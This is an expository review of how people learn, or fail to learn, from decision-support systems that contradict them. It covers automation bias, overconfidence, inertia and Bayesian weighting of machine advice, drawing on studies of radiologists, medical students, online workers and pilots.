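# Automation bias, overconfidence and inertia as obstacles to learning from decision-support systems

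## What it means to learn from a machine that disagrees with you

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and banks use them to judge loan applications. In full automation, by contrast, the output takes effect without anyone's approval. Most studies of decision-support systems test whether people decide better with the machine than without it. Fewer examine what people learn from using it, such as whether a doctor who has used a diagnostic program for a year can read scans without it better than before.

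Contradictions, in which a person's answer differs from the machine's, matter most for learning from a decision-support system. When the machine is right, a contradiction exposes the person's mistake, which they could learn from. People often do not, and researchers have named three obstacles. They accept the machine's output without forming their own judgement (automation bias), overestimate their own knowledge (overconfidence), or keep using an old method after it has clearly failed (inertia).

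*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China who were given a typical decision-support system, a program for detecting lung cancer. The program examines a chest CT scan, outlines a nodule in bright green and displays the probability that it is malignant, along with measurements such as its volume. The trainees then classify the scan as benign or malignant and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The program was right on 25 of the study's 30 test scans. The trainees were told that it made mistakes and that the diagnosis remained their own responsibility.

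### Three things a user can learn

A trainee who works through scans with this program may learn about the task, in this case what a malignant nodule looks like. The trainee may also learn how often the machine is wrong and on what kind of scan, as well as the limits of his or her own knowledge.

He and colleagues took measurements that bear on each of these. For the task, they looked at accuracy on scans that trainees read with the program off. For the machine, they compared how often trainees departed from its classification when it was right and when it was wrong. This measure is ambiguous, since a trainee may reject a wrong output either from knowing the program's weak spots or from reading the scan well, and He and colleagues themselves treat it as a sign of knowledge about scans. For self-knowledge they computed calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are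 right:

Calibration = −|K − p|

Here K is the trainee's average confidence, rescaled to run from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty), and p is the share of scans the trainee got right. A perfect score is zero, and a trainee with an average confidence of 0.85 who gets 70% right scores −0.15. Because the formula uses averages, trainees who are sure about the scans they get wrong and unsure about the ones they get right can still score zero.

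*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that competence, reliance on the machine and the ability to judge one's own performance can change separately, and that none can substitute for the others. Learning about the machine may even get in the way of learning about the task, because a user who discovers that the program is nearly always right has a sensible reason to stop examining the scans.

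Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, builds a formal model around this possibility, which he calls the accuracy paradox: an assistant that never errs may teach people less than one they know to be fallible. His evidence so far consists of simulations, which work out what the model implies without testing whether people behave that way. One part of the model describes how a user's estimate of the machine's reliability changes with experience:

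estimated reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

In this formula, ρ₀ is the reliability the user heard about at the start, n is the number of outputs the user has seen since, and m is the number of those that proved right. The weight κ is the number of cases the initial statement counts for. Suppose a hospital tells a doctor that a program is right 90% of the time, and the doctor gives that statement the weight of 10 cases. She then sees 20 outputs, of which 12 prove right. Her estimate falls to (9 + 12)/30, or 70%.

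The formula requires m, so somebody has to tell the doctor which outputs were right. If only one diagnosis can be correct and the machine contradicts her, she can conclude that she, the machine or both made a mistake, but not which. In Trattner's model, an independent source provides a correct explanation after every case. Doctors seldom get this in practice. In the lung study, they needed three years of follow-up to establish that nodules were benign.

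### Why changing an answer is not yet learning

Learning from a machine that disagrees with you means a lasting change in judgement that shows on new cases decided without the machine, whereas switching means changing your answer on the current case after seeing the machine's. Experiments record switching far more often, mainly because it is easy to record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use machine advice. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise. Eight reported the "switch fraction", the percentage of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. The review found little work on how people's reliance develops over time.

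A doctor may switch from a wrong answer to the machine's right one for quite different reasons. She may have looked at the scan again, found the shadow she had missed and learned where to look next time. Or she may have copied the answer because the machine has a good record. Her final diagnosis and score are the same in both cases.

In an example Trattner gives from outside medicine, an assistant assesses the claim that adults who take no regular exercise perform better after drinking a sports drink. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right verdict is "insufficient evidence". Someone who remembers that verdict has an answer about one drink, while someone who has learned to ask whether the people studied are the people the claim is about can use that question on any topic. To tell the two apart, one has to give them a new claim without the assistant's verdict, such as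 a claim about a reading app for adults that researchers have tried only on children.

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before anyone studied AI assistance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what people do during practice, and learning as what they retain later or carry over to new problems. Performance is often a poor guide to learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams, who may do well the next morning and remember little a month later. They criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies for conflating the two. It aimed to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on student learning, and found an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. Yan and colleagues think this large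 effect probably reflects success on the task at hand.

Only an unaided test on new cases can show whether someone has learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), for example, participants first solve board game positions with an AI system's support, then try a new position with similar motifs alone. The position must be new because a person could solve an old one from memory. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a common, fuller design that measures people before, during and after AI assistance.

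Scores on an unaided test are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Scores usually drop when a useful tool is removed, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this does not by itself show harm, since the person may be as capable as before and merely lack the tool. A rise over time is just as ambiguous, because people also improve through practice alone. The informative comparison is with people who spent the same time on the same cases, either without the machine or with a different form of help. Such comparisons sometimes detect no lasting effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which assistance improved decisions while it lasted, but the researchers detected neither a later loss of skill nor any learning that carried over.

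### Following the machine too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do with an output, not whether they learn from it.

Researchers count over-reliance and under-reliance in different ways. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends with a wrong answer after wrong advice has over-relied, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice and the machine can hardly have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 to count only cases in which the machine contradicts the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts this approach, on the ground that nobody can infer reliance when the two agreed from the start. Under this definition, a person over-relies by giving up a right answer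 for the machine's wrong one, and under-relies by keeping a wrong answer when the machine has the right one.

The same people commonly reject right advice and accept wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the machine's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the right advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart, but only slightly. They correctly followed or overrode the advice in about 64% of trials, whereas accepting all of it would have been correct in 75%.

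Participants who saw more detailed displays accepted more advice, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling the two apart. Those who saw only an overall recommendation followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. Those who also saw explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of data followed 77.4% of the right advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice. The added detail therefore reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

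A user who accepts everything from a fairly accurate machine can thus score well without learning anything about the task. Even perfect reliance would not prove that the user had learned about the task, since it might come from knowing very well when the machine tends to be wrong.

### Learning from a contradiction in four steps

In *How and What Can Humans Learn from Being in the Loop?*, Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2020) treat contradictions as central to learning from a machine. They started from interactive machine learning, in which people correct a system's mistakes so that it improves, and asked whether the system could also correct people. Part of their inspiration came from the board game Go. Fan Hui, a former European champion, lost to the program AlphaGo and afterwards described studying his defeats and perhaps changing his game.

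They set out the process in four steps:

1. A person makes a decision from his or her own knowledge.
2. The person receives a machine prediction that conflicts with that knowledge but leads to a more accurate decision.
3. The person recognises a possible error in the original decision.
4. With the help of the conflicting information, and of explanations if there are any, the person takes in the new insight and improves his or her own skill.

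Switching can occur without the fourth step and, when somebody simply copies, without the third.

The steps rest on research into learning from errors, which the psychologist Janet Metcalfe reviewed in 2017. According to Metcalfe et al. (2024), experiments have mostly shown that a person's own earlier error helps them remember the right answer, provided that corrective feedback follows. Early learning theorists had feared that making a mistake would entrench it. People can learn from failed attempts, though not always as much as from successful ones. Learning from an error demands a fair amount of the learner, who has to notice the error and then accept, understand and retain the correction.

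People accept a correction less readily from a machine than from a teacher or an answer key, because the machine may be the one that is wrong. But they can resist an answer key too. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) raises the possibility that people distrust a correct answer that differs from their own if nobody gives them a reason for it.

The three obstacles that Abdel-Karim and colleagues name can each be matched to a step in this process. Automation bias interferes at the first step, since a person who has formed no answer has nothing for the machine to contradict. Overconfidence interferes at the third, where the person blames the machine for the disagreement. Inertia can interfere at the fourth, where the person may admit the mistake but handle the next case in the old way. This is a simplification, because automation bias can also lead someone to drop an answer they have already formed.

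### The contradiction matrix

Abdel-Karim and colleagues ran an experiment with one lung specialist to see what happens when a machine contradicts an expert. They trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from a public database of the US National Institutes of Health. The specialist read 20 X-rays, chose one of eight diagnoses for each and stated how certain he was. He then saw the machine's diagnosis for each X-ray and could change his own, thinking aloud throughout. The second round repeated this procedure with new X-rays, but he also saw the probabilities that the machine assigned to the possible diseases.

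The researchers arranged the results in a "contradiction matrix", which sorts cases by whether the human and the machine were each right. The human should learn from the cases where only the machine was right, and somebody should correct the machine where only the human was right. The results below are converted from the published percentages into numbers of X-rays.

| | Both right | Only machine right | Only doctor right | Both wrong | Doctor's accuracy |
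|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, before seeing the machine's answer | 2 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 15% |
| Round one, after | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 25% |
| Round two, before seeing the machine's answer | 1 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| Round two, after | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 40% |

(The paper prints the doctor's total accuracy after round one as 0.35. This is a misprint, since the cells add up to 0.25, which is also the figure in the text.)

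The machine was right on 12 of the 20 X-rays in each round. In round one, the doctor's first diagnoses were right on three, barely more than the average of 2.5 expected from guessing among eight options. His low score is less damning because he had only a single image per case, often of low resolution, without the other information about the patient that a doctor would normally have.

The column for cases in which only the machine was right shows the mistakes that the machine's answer could have revealed to the doctor. These cases fell from ten to eight in round one and from eleven to seven in round two, so most of the mistakes remained after the machine contradicted him. If he had copied the machine every time, he would have reached 60% accuracy in both rounds. He ended at 25% and 40%, which shows considerable under-reliance, but also that he was not simply copying.

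He changed seven diagnoses in round one for a net gain of two right answers, and twelve in round two for a net gain of four. The matrix gives only totals, so it does not show how each diagnosis changed. At least one change in round one must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, because seven changes cannot otherwise produce a net gain of two. He may also have switched to the machine's answer when it was wrong. The matrix does not show whether he did, because there were eight options and the "both wrong" cell combines cases where he and the machine chose the same wrong diagnosis with cases where they chose different ones. For the same reason, the total number of contradictions is uncertain. In round one it was between eleven and eighteen.

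The doctor showed some sign of the third step, recognizing a possible error, when he said, "The system makes me aware of something here. I haven't seen this before." There are also hints of resistance. In four cases in round one, he wanted to point out features he thought the machine had missed. But he was right and the machine wrong in only one case that round, so in at least three of the four, either his diagnosis was wrong or the machine's was right.

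Abdel-Karim and colleagues conclude that showing the machine's uncertainty can greatly increase an expert's willingness to reconsider. The counts are too small to support this conclusion. On the net figures, the doctor switched to the right answer in two of ten cases without the probabilities and in four of eleven with them. If the probabilities made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). The two rounds used different X-rays, and the doctor had more practice with the system by the second, so either of these could also explain the difference.

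The choice of images limits the findings further. The researchers picked X-rays on which the machine did well, so that the doctor would not immediately dismiss it. The machine had recognised none of the test images of fibrosis, a scarring of the lung, so they took fibrosis examples from the set they had used to tune it. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how well the machine would do on ordinary patients. "Right" here means agreement with the database's labels, and the machine was trained on labels from the same source, so any quirk in the labelling would make it look more accurate.

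The largest gap in the evidence on learning is the lack of an unaided test. The doctor made his second diagnoses on X-rays he had just read, with the machine's answers in front of him, so the rise in accuracy measures only useful switching. Abdel-Karim and colleagues present their results as first indications and call for further research, and a 2023 follow-up studied the narrower question of how machine output can prompt doctors to reflect. The 2020 data include something close to an unaided test, though only by accident. At the start of round two, the doctor diagnosed new X-rays before seeing the machine's answers but after a full round of contradictions. He got four right, against three at the start of round one. The difference is only one X-ray, on a different set of images and with no second doctor for comparison, so it doesn't show whether he had learned anything.

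## How a contradiction should change a belief, and three ways it fails to

The lung specialist kept most of his wrong diagnoses after the machine contradicted them. How much he should have changed his mind depends on how sure he had reason to be and how strong the machine's evidence was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### One patient

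The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. With a weight on each source of evidence, the rule reads:

log[p′/(1 − p′)] = d · log[p/(1 − p)] + b · log(L)

The person gave probability p before seeing the machine's output and p′ afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the machine produces this output when the disease is present divided by how often it does so when the disease is absent. The weight d applies to the person's initial belief and the weight b to the machine's evidence. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. The economist David Grether introduced the weights in 1980 to describe people who depart from the rule. A weight below 1 gives the belief or evidence too little influence, and a weight above 1 gives it too much.

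Suppose a physician gives a disease a probability of 30%. The machine flags 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who do not (its false alarm rate), so L is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If it flags this patient, the odds should grow ninefold, from 3 to 7 to 27 to 7, a probability of 79%. The table compares this with three other ways the case could go.

| | Starting belief | d | b | New belief |
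|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 30% | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Too little weight on the machine | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 45% |
| No weight on one's own belief | 30% | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Starting belief too low | 5% | 1 | 1 | 32% |

A physician who gives the machine a weight of 0.3 still thinks the disease less likely than not, so she keeps her original answer. A physician who ignores her own belief, setting d to zero, ends at 90% instead of 79%, though both estimates would usually lead to the same decision. The error matters more for a patient whose chance of disease she had good reason to put at 1%. A flag should raise that estimate only to 8%, but she would again end at 90%.

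In the last row, the physician gives the machine's answer the right weight, but she had misjudged the scan, starting at 5% when it warranted 30%. An observer who saw her keep her answer might wrongly conclude that she distrusted the machine.

### From one patient to the next

In a simple model of learning, an estimate moves after each case by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (outcome − old estimate)

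The outcome is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose the physician thinks that images of a certain kind show disease 30% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. After ten such cases with known outcomes, her estimate will average about 66% if α is 0.2, but only about 37% if α is 0.02. At the lower rate, she would need about 110 cases to reach the average estimate she would reach in ten at the higher rate.

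A low rate can be appropriate. Trattner's formula for estimating a machine's reliability implies the same kind of rule, but its rate falls as experience accumulates. An estimate based on four earlier cases should move by a fifth of the next error, and one based on 49 by a fiftieth. A rate of 0.02 is therefore about right for a physician whose estimate of 30% is based on 49 comparable patients, but much too low for one who was guessing.

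The rule also depends on known outcomes. If a physician lacks them and treats the machine's flags as outcomes, her estimate of how common the disease is will drift towards the rate at which the machine flags images. When 70% of the images show disease, the machine in the example flags 66% of them, so her estimate would be nearly right. When only 5% do, it flags 14%, and about two thirds of those flags are false alarms. She would come to believe that the disease is nearly three times as common as it is.

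### Where each obstacle comes in

Automation bias keeps people from forming an estimate of their own that the outcome could contradict. A physician who would have put the chance of disease at 30% may adopt the machine's 90% without forming her own view. When a biopsy later confirms the disease, she sees a gap of 10 percentage points between estimate and outcome instead of 70, and she attributes that gap to the machine's estimate rather than her own.

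Overconfidence leaves the person's own estimate in place but makes it too extreme, or gives it too much weight. The physician who began at 5% ends at 32%, keeps her answer and has no reason to suspect a mistake. But if a biopsy then confirms the disease, her original error is 95 points, so under the learning rule she revises her belief more than a colleague who had said 30%. In this model, overconfidence mainly blocks learning when the machine's output is the only sign that something is wrong.

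With inertia, the person notices the error but barely changes their estimate. At a learning rate of 0.02, an error of 70 points moves the estimate by 1.4 points.

These distinctions are a simplification. A small shift after a contradiction could come from overconfidence, distrust of the machine or inertia, and a single pair of before-and-after probabilities is not enough to identify which. The learning rule is also too simple because it tracks only one number, whereas a trainee has to learn which features of an image matter and may have to give up a whole way of reading scans.

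### Radiologists who gave the machine a quarter of its weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated both weights in an experiment with 227 radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and the rest worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding on a chest X-ray, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. CheXpert, a program trained on 224,316 X-rays, also gave a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two findings, a clouded area in the lung and an abnormality of the heart or central chest.

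Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the machine's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the machine and then read the same patients with it.

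Only the last two versions show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the machine, so the weights are estimated from the 68 radiologists in those versions. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

By that standard the machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the machine's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the machine lacked, reduced their average error by 4.0%. The machine's output improved accuracy when the machine gave a finding a very low probability, and when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when the machine's probability was in the middle range, and when the radiologist was already confident that the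 finding was absent.

The estimated weight on the machine's evidence, b, was 0.26, and the weight on the radiologist's own belief, d, was 0.88. With these weights, the physician in the worked example would move from 30% to 46%, when she should reach 79%. Agarwal and colleagues call this pattern (b smaller than d) "automation neglect" and the reverse "automation bias". Their definition concerns only the weights, so a radiologist who gave the machine too much weight would count as biased even if she had studied the X-ray thoroughly and had not used the machine in place of her own examination.

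The direction of this result is more secure than its size. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three models, which differ in whether they assume radiologists allow for the overlap between their own evidence and the machine's. The estimate of b was 0.26, 0.25 or 0.53 depending on the model, always well below d. In their November 2025 revision, they had used a different machine-learning method for one step of the estimation and obtained almost the same weights, 0.26 and 0.87. They preregistered the experiment but not the model estimation. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the machine than without it.

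The radiologists may have given the program's output little weight because they reasoned badly, or they may have updated sensibly from a mistaken idea of how good the program was. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right. The radiologists had read about the program's performance and seen 50 example cases with its output.

Agarwal and colleagues left two weeks between sessions so that radiologists would not remember what the machine had reported about a patient, and the gaps appear to have worked. Radiologists moved towards the machine's probability when they could see it, but having seen it in an earlier session had no detectable effect on how they later read the same X-ray. This is weak evidence about what they could have learned with feedback, because the experiment was not designed around telling them whether they or the machine had been right.

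### Counting the same evidence twice

The best-fitting model assumes that radiologists treat the machine's evidence as independent of their own. Its misfit score was 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the two models that allow for overlap. But the two sets of evidence overlapped a good deal, since they came from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in 22 has a disease, which is odds of 1 to 21. A certain shadow appears on the scans of 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds by 9, which gives 9 to 21, or 30%. Now suppose the machine flags every scan with this shadow and no others. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, as in the worked example, but its flag adds nothing to what she has already seen, so the correct probability is still 30%. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she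 counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by 9 again and arriving at 79%.

Most real cases lie in between. If half of the machine's evidence is new to her, measured on the logarithmic scale, the right multiplier is 3 and the answer is 56%. If none of it overlaps with hers, the answer is 79%, and treating the two sets of evidence as independent does no harm, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds in a related model.

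Ignoring the overlap between a radiologist's evidence and the machine's can even push her belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have some finding, but the machine usually gives it a probability of about 60% on scans with a shadow like the one she sees. An output of 30% should make her less confident, because it is low for scans with that shadow. If she compares it with the 10% for all patients, it will seem to support the finding. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the evidence as independent would move a radiologist the wrong way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, access to the machine increased the average distance between the radiologist's estimate and the expert standard by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4%, the direction was right but the radiologist could overshoot, and the distance grew by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, there was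 no risk of overshooting, and the distance shrank by 0.095. Weighted by their shares of readings, the gains and losses nearly cancel, which fits the lack of any average improvement.

Underweighting the machine limits the damage from ignoring the overlap. A radiologist with the estimated weights who starts at 30% ends at 46%. That is far too low if all the machine's evidence is new to her, too high if none of it is, and about right if a little under a third of it is. Raising her weight on the machine without teaching her about the overlap could therefore make her less accurate on some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, as long as radiologists make both mistakes, most cases are best decided by either the radiologist or the machine alone.

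*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models when low trust protects people in this way. Someone who ignores the overlap entirely can do worse with a weak machine than alone if she already has more than a fraction 1 − b/2 of the machine's evidence, where b is the weight she gives the machine. That threshold is 50% at a full weight of 1 and rises to about 86% at a weight of 0.285.

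Kong and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.285 themselves, using data from 315 online workers who answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer, saw a response from one of two chat assistants (GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b) and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but workers with GPT-4o reached only 85.1%, below the 88.4% it scored alone. They followed it in about 70% of disagreements, whereas a rule based on their stated confidence and its record on each question would have followed it in about 92%. Kong and colleagues reject the idea that these workers ignored the overlap completely. They cannot say how well the workers allowed for it because it was small, an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's.

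### Students who gave the machine too much weight

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the opposite error. They gave 15 prescribing cases each to 257 medical students in China, who were in their fourth to sixth year of study, though the paper often calls them physicians. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then revise the split. About half also saw a written explanation of the advice. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank that supplied the cases, and the students got 61.7% right on a separate test from the same bank.

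To measure reliance, the researchers asked how accurate the AI would have to be for Bayes' rule to produce the shift that a student made. They assumed that a wrong recommendation was equally likely to be any of the four wrong drugs. An AI that is right 73% of the time then has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/(0.27/4), or about 10.8, and its recommendation should raise a drug from 30% to 82%. A student who goes from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its own formula yields 77%.)

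With explanations, students updated as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. All four exceed the AI's true accuracy of 73%, so students gave its advice too much weight even without explanations, and explanations increased the excess. If d stays at 1, these figures correspond to values of b between about 1.1 and 1.4.

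The explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluent explanations, which they assume are equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. They did not have anyone rate the explanations, so they are inferring the mechanism from how students responded.

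The excess may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Students knew from the instructions only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was consistent with what they knew. The measure is also very sensitive near certainty. A student who moves from 90% to 99% has updated correctly for an AI that is right 73% of the time, but one who rounds up to 100% is recorded as believing that the AI never errs. Many final answers must have been close to certainty, since they averaged about 0.9 on an index where 1 means complete certainty in one drug. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by treating probabilities below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95%.

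### Why the results point in opposite directions

| | Participants | What the machine showed | Standard for the machine's evidence | Weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | A probability for each finding | What each probability implied about the experts' verdict | 0.26 |
| Kong and colleagues | Online workers | A chat response | The AI's accuracy on each question | 0.285 |
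| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | One or two recommended drugs, with or without an explanation | The AI's overall accuracy, 73% | About 1.1 to 1.4 |

Expertise does not explain the difference. Experienced radiologists have more reason than students to trust their own reading, but the online workers were not experts and underweighted the AI about as much as the radiologists did. Alone, the workers got 61.2% of their questions right, almost the same as the students' 61.7%. The order of events does not explain the difference either, because both the workers and the students answered before seeing the advice.

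The form of the advice probably explains some of it. Khanna and colleagues showed half of their students a single recommended drug and the other half two drugs with a probability for each. Students who saw probabilities and no explanation, the condition closest to the radiologists', updated as if the AI were about 76% accurate on average, which is nearly correct. This format removes most of the excess, but the resulting weight is still far from 0.26.

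A larger part may come from the standard that each study uses. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 51% of the time on the other half. A user who knows only the average, 75%, should give every answer a likelihood ratio of 3, but the true ratio on the easier half is 99. Measured against that true ratio, her weight is about 0.24, although she has made perfect use of what she knows. Kong and colleagues' standard was the AI's accuracy on each question, measured over as many as 50 attempts, and the workers could not see that accuracy. This problem matters less for the radiologists, who saw a probability for every case, but they too had to work out from a few examples how strong the evidence was at a given probability. Khanna and colleagues used the overall average as their standard, so this effect could not lower their estimate.

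The starting belief also affects whether people revise too much or too little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a data-generating process, the way a source produces its messages), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each. Participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation of "over" or "under", and could then revise. The AI was right on 76.3% of the photographs. It recommended "over" for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. When it recommended "over" to participants who had put the probability at 10% or less, their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. If the AI's evidence was independent of theirs, even someone who started at 10% should have ended at only 24%. The same recommendation moved participants who had started just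 below 50% by about 8 points, although the correct shift from 45% would have been about 24.

The same people gave the same machine too much weight when it contradicted a confident belief and too little when they were unsure, so no single value of b can describe both. The log-odds formula with fixed weights implies the largest shifts in the middle of the scale. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted their participants' answers better than this formula. Under one of them, people move part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation, and do not move if they already agree. The formula did better in an early version of the radiology study, where it outperformed 11 alternatives.

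Not knowing the machine's overall accuracy does not seem to explain the pattern. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group, and they updated much as the others did. A study may therefore find that people underweight the machine if most of them begin unsure, or overweight it if many begin confident and wrong, even if the people and the machine are the same.

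## Automation bias: following the machine without checking it

Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias by how much weight people give the machine. The term originally concerned whether people examine the evidence themselves. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, which here means doing what the machine says.

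The definition covers two kinds of error. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down a healthy engine because a warning system wrongly reports a fire, and an omission error by overlooking a real fire because no warning came. Both happen only when the machine fails. Researchers study the bias through such failures because, when the machine is right, people who check it and people who don't mostly give the same answer.

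### The cockpit experiments

In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of these pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

Mosier and colleagues later found both omission and commission errors in another flight simulation, and Skitka and colleagues found the same with students who monitored simulated flight instruments. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews this research. In the student study, participants with an automated aid responded correctly more often than those without one when the aid worked, but made more errors when it was imperfect. Skitka and colleagues had told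 them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were completely reliable, yet many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. This is unusually good evidence of a bias, because the students knew they had a more reliable source in front of them.

### Complacency, justified trust and anchoring

Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Unlike a complacent operator, someone with automation bias may pay close attention to the machine's output and neglect everything else. In practice the two are hard to separate because either can produce an omission error, and Alberdi and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on what complacency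 is or how to measure it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in an influential 2010 review that both result from how people divide their attention.

Trust in a machine is justified when it matches the machine's record. Someone who skips a check because the program has been right on the last thousand similar cases may be using her time well.

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. It can affect a person who has examined the evidence with care. A common measure is the weight of advice:

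weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, then settles on 30% after seeing a machine estimate of 40%, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If she and the machine are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, averaging the two estimates is the best choice, so moving towards the machine's estimate is not in itself a mistake.

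### Why people stop checking

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for healthcare managers, lists three causes of over-reliance, drawn from Parasuraman and Manzey and from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, they believe the technology's analysis is better than their own, and they put in less effort when they can leave some of the responsibility to the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey's account also includes limited attention. A person with several tasks has to neglect something, and the task a machine is already handling is an obvious one to neglect.

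Research on electronic prescribing supports the first cause most directly. In Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues' *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), 120 participants prescribed medicines in a simulated system whose safety alerts were correct, incorrect or switched off. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors. Incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the type of scenario, and led to commission errors in 52% to 66% of cases. In tests of this kind, participants can find the mistake by checking the relevant drug references, but fewer of them open the references when the alerts are incorrect than when there are none. Those who spend less time on the references make more errors of both kinds.

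There is weaker evidence that people follow machines because they believe machines are superior. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from a machine, but wrong advice misled them just as much. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction about a teacher when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the third experiment, civil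 servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's prediction. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a readiness to accept advice from anyone who seems qualified.

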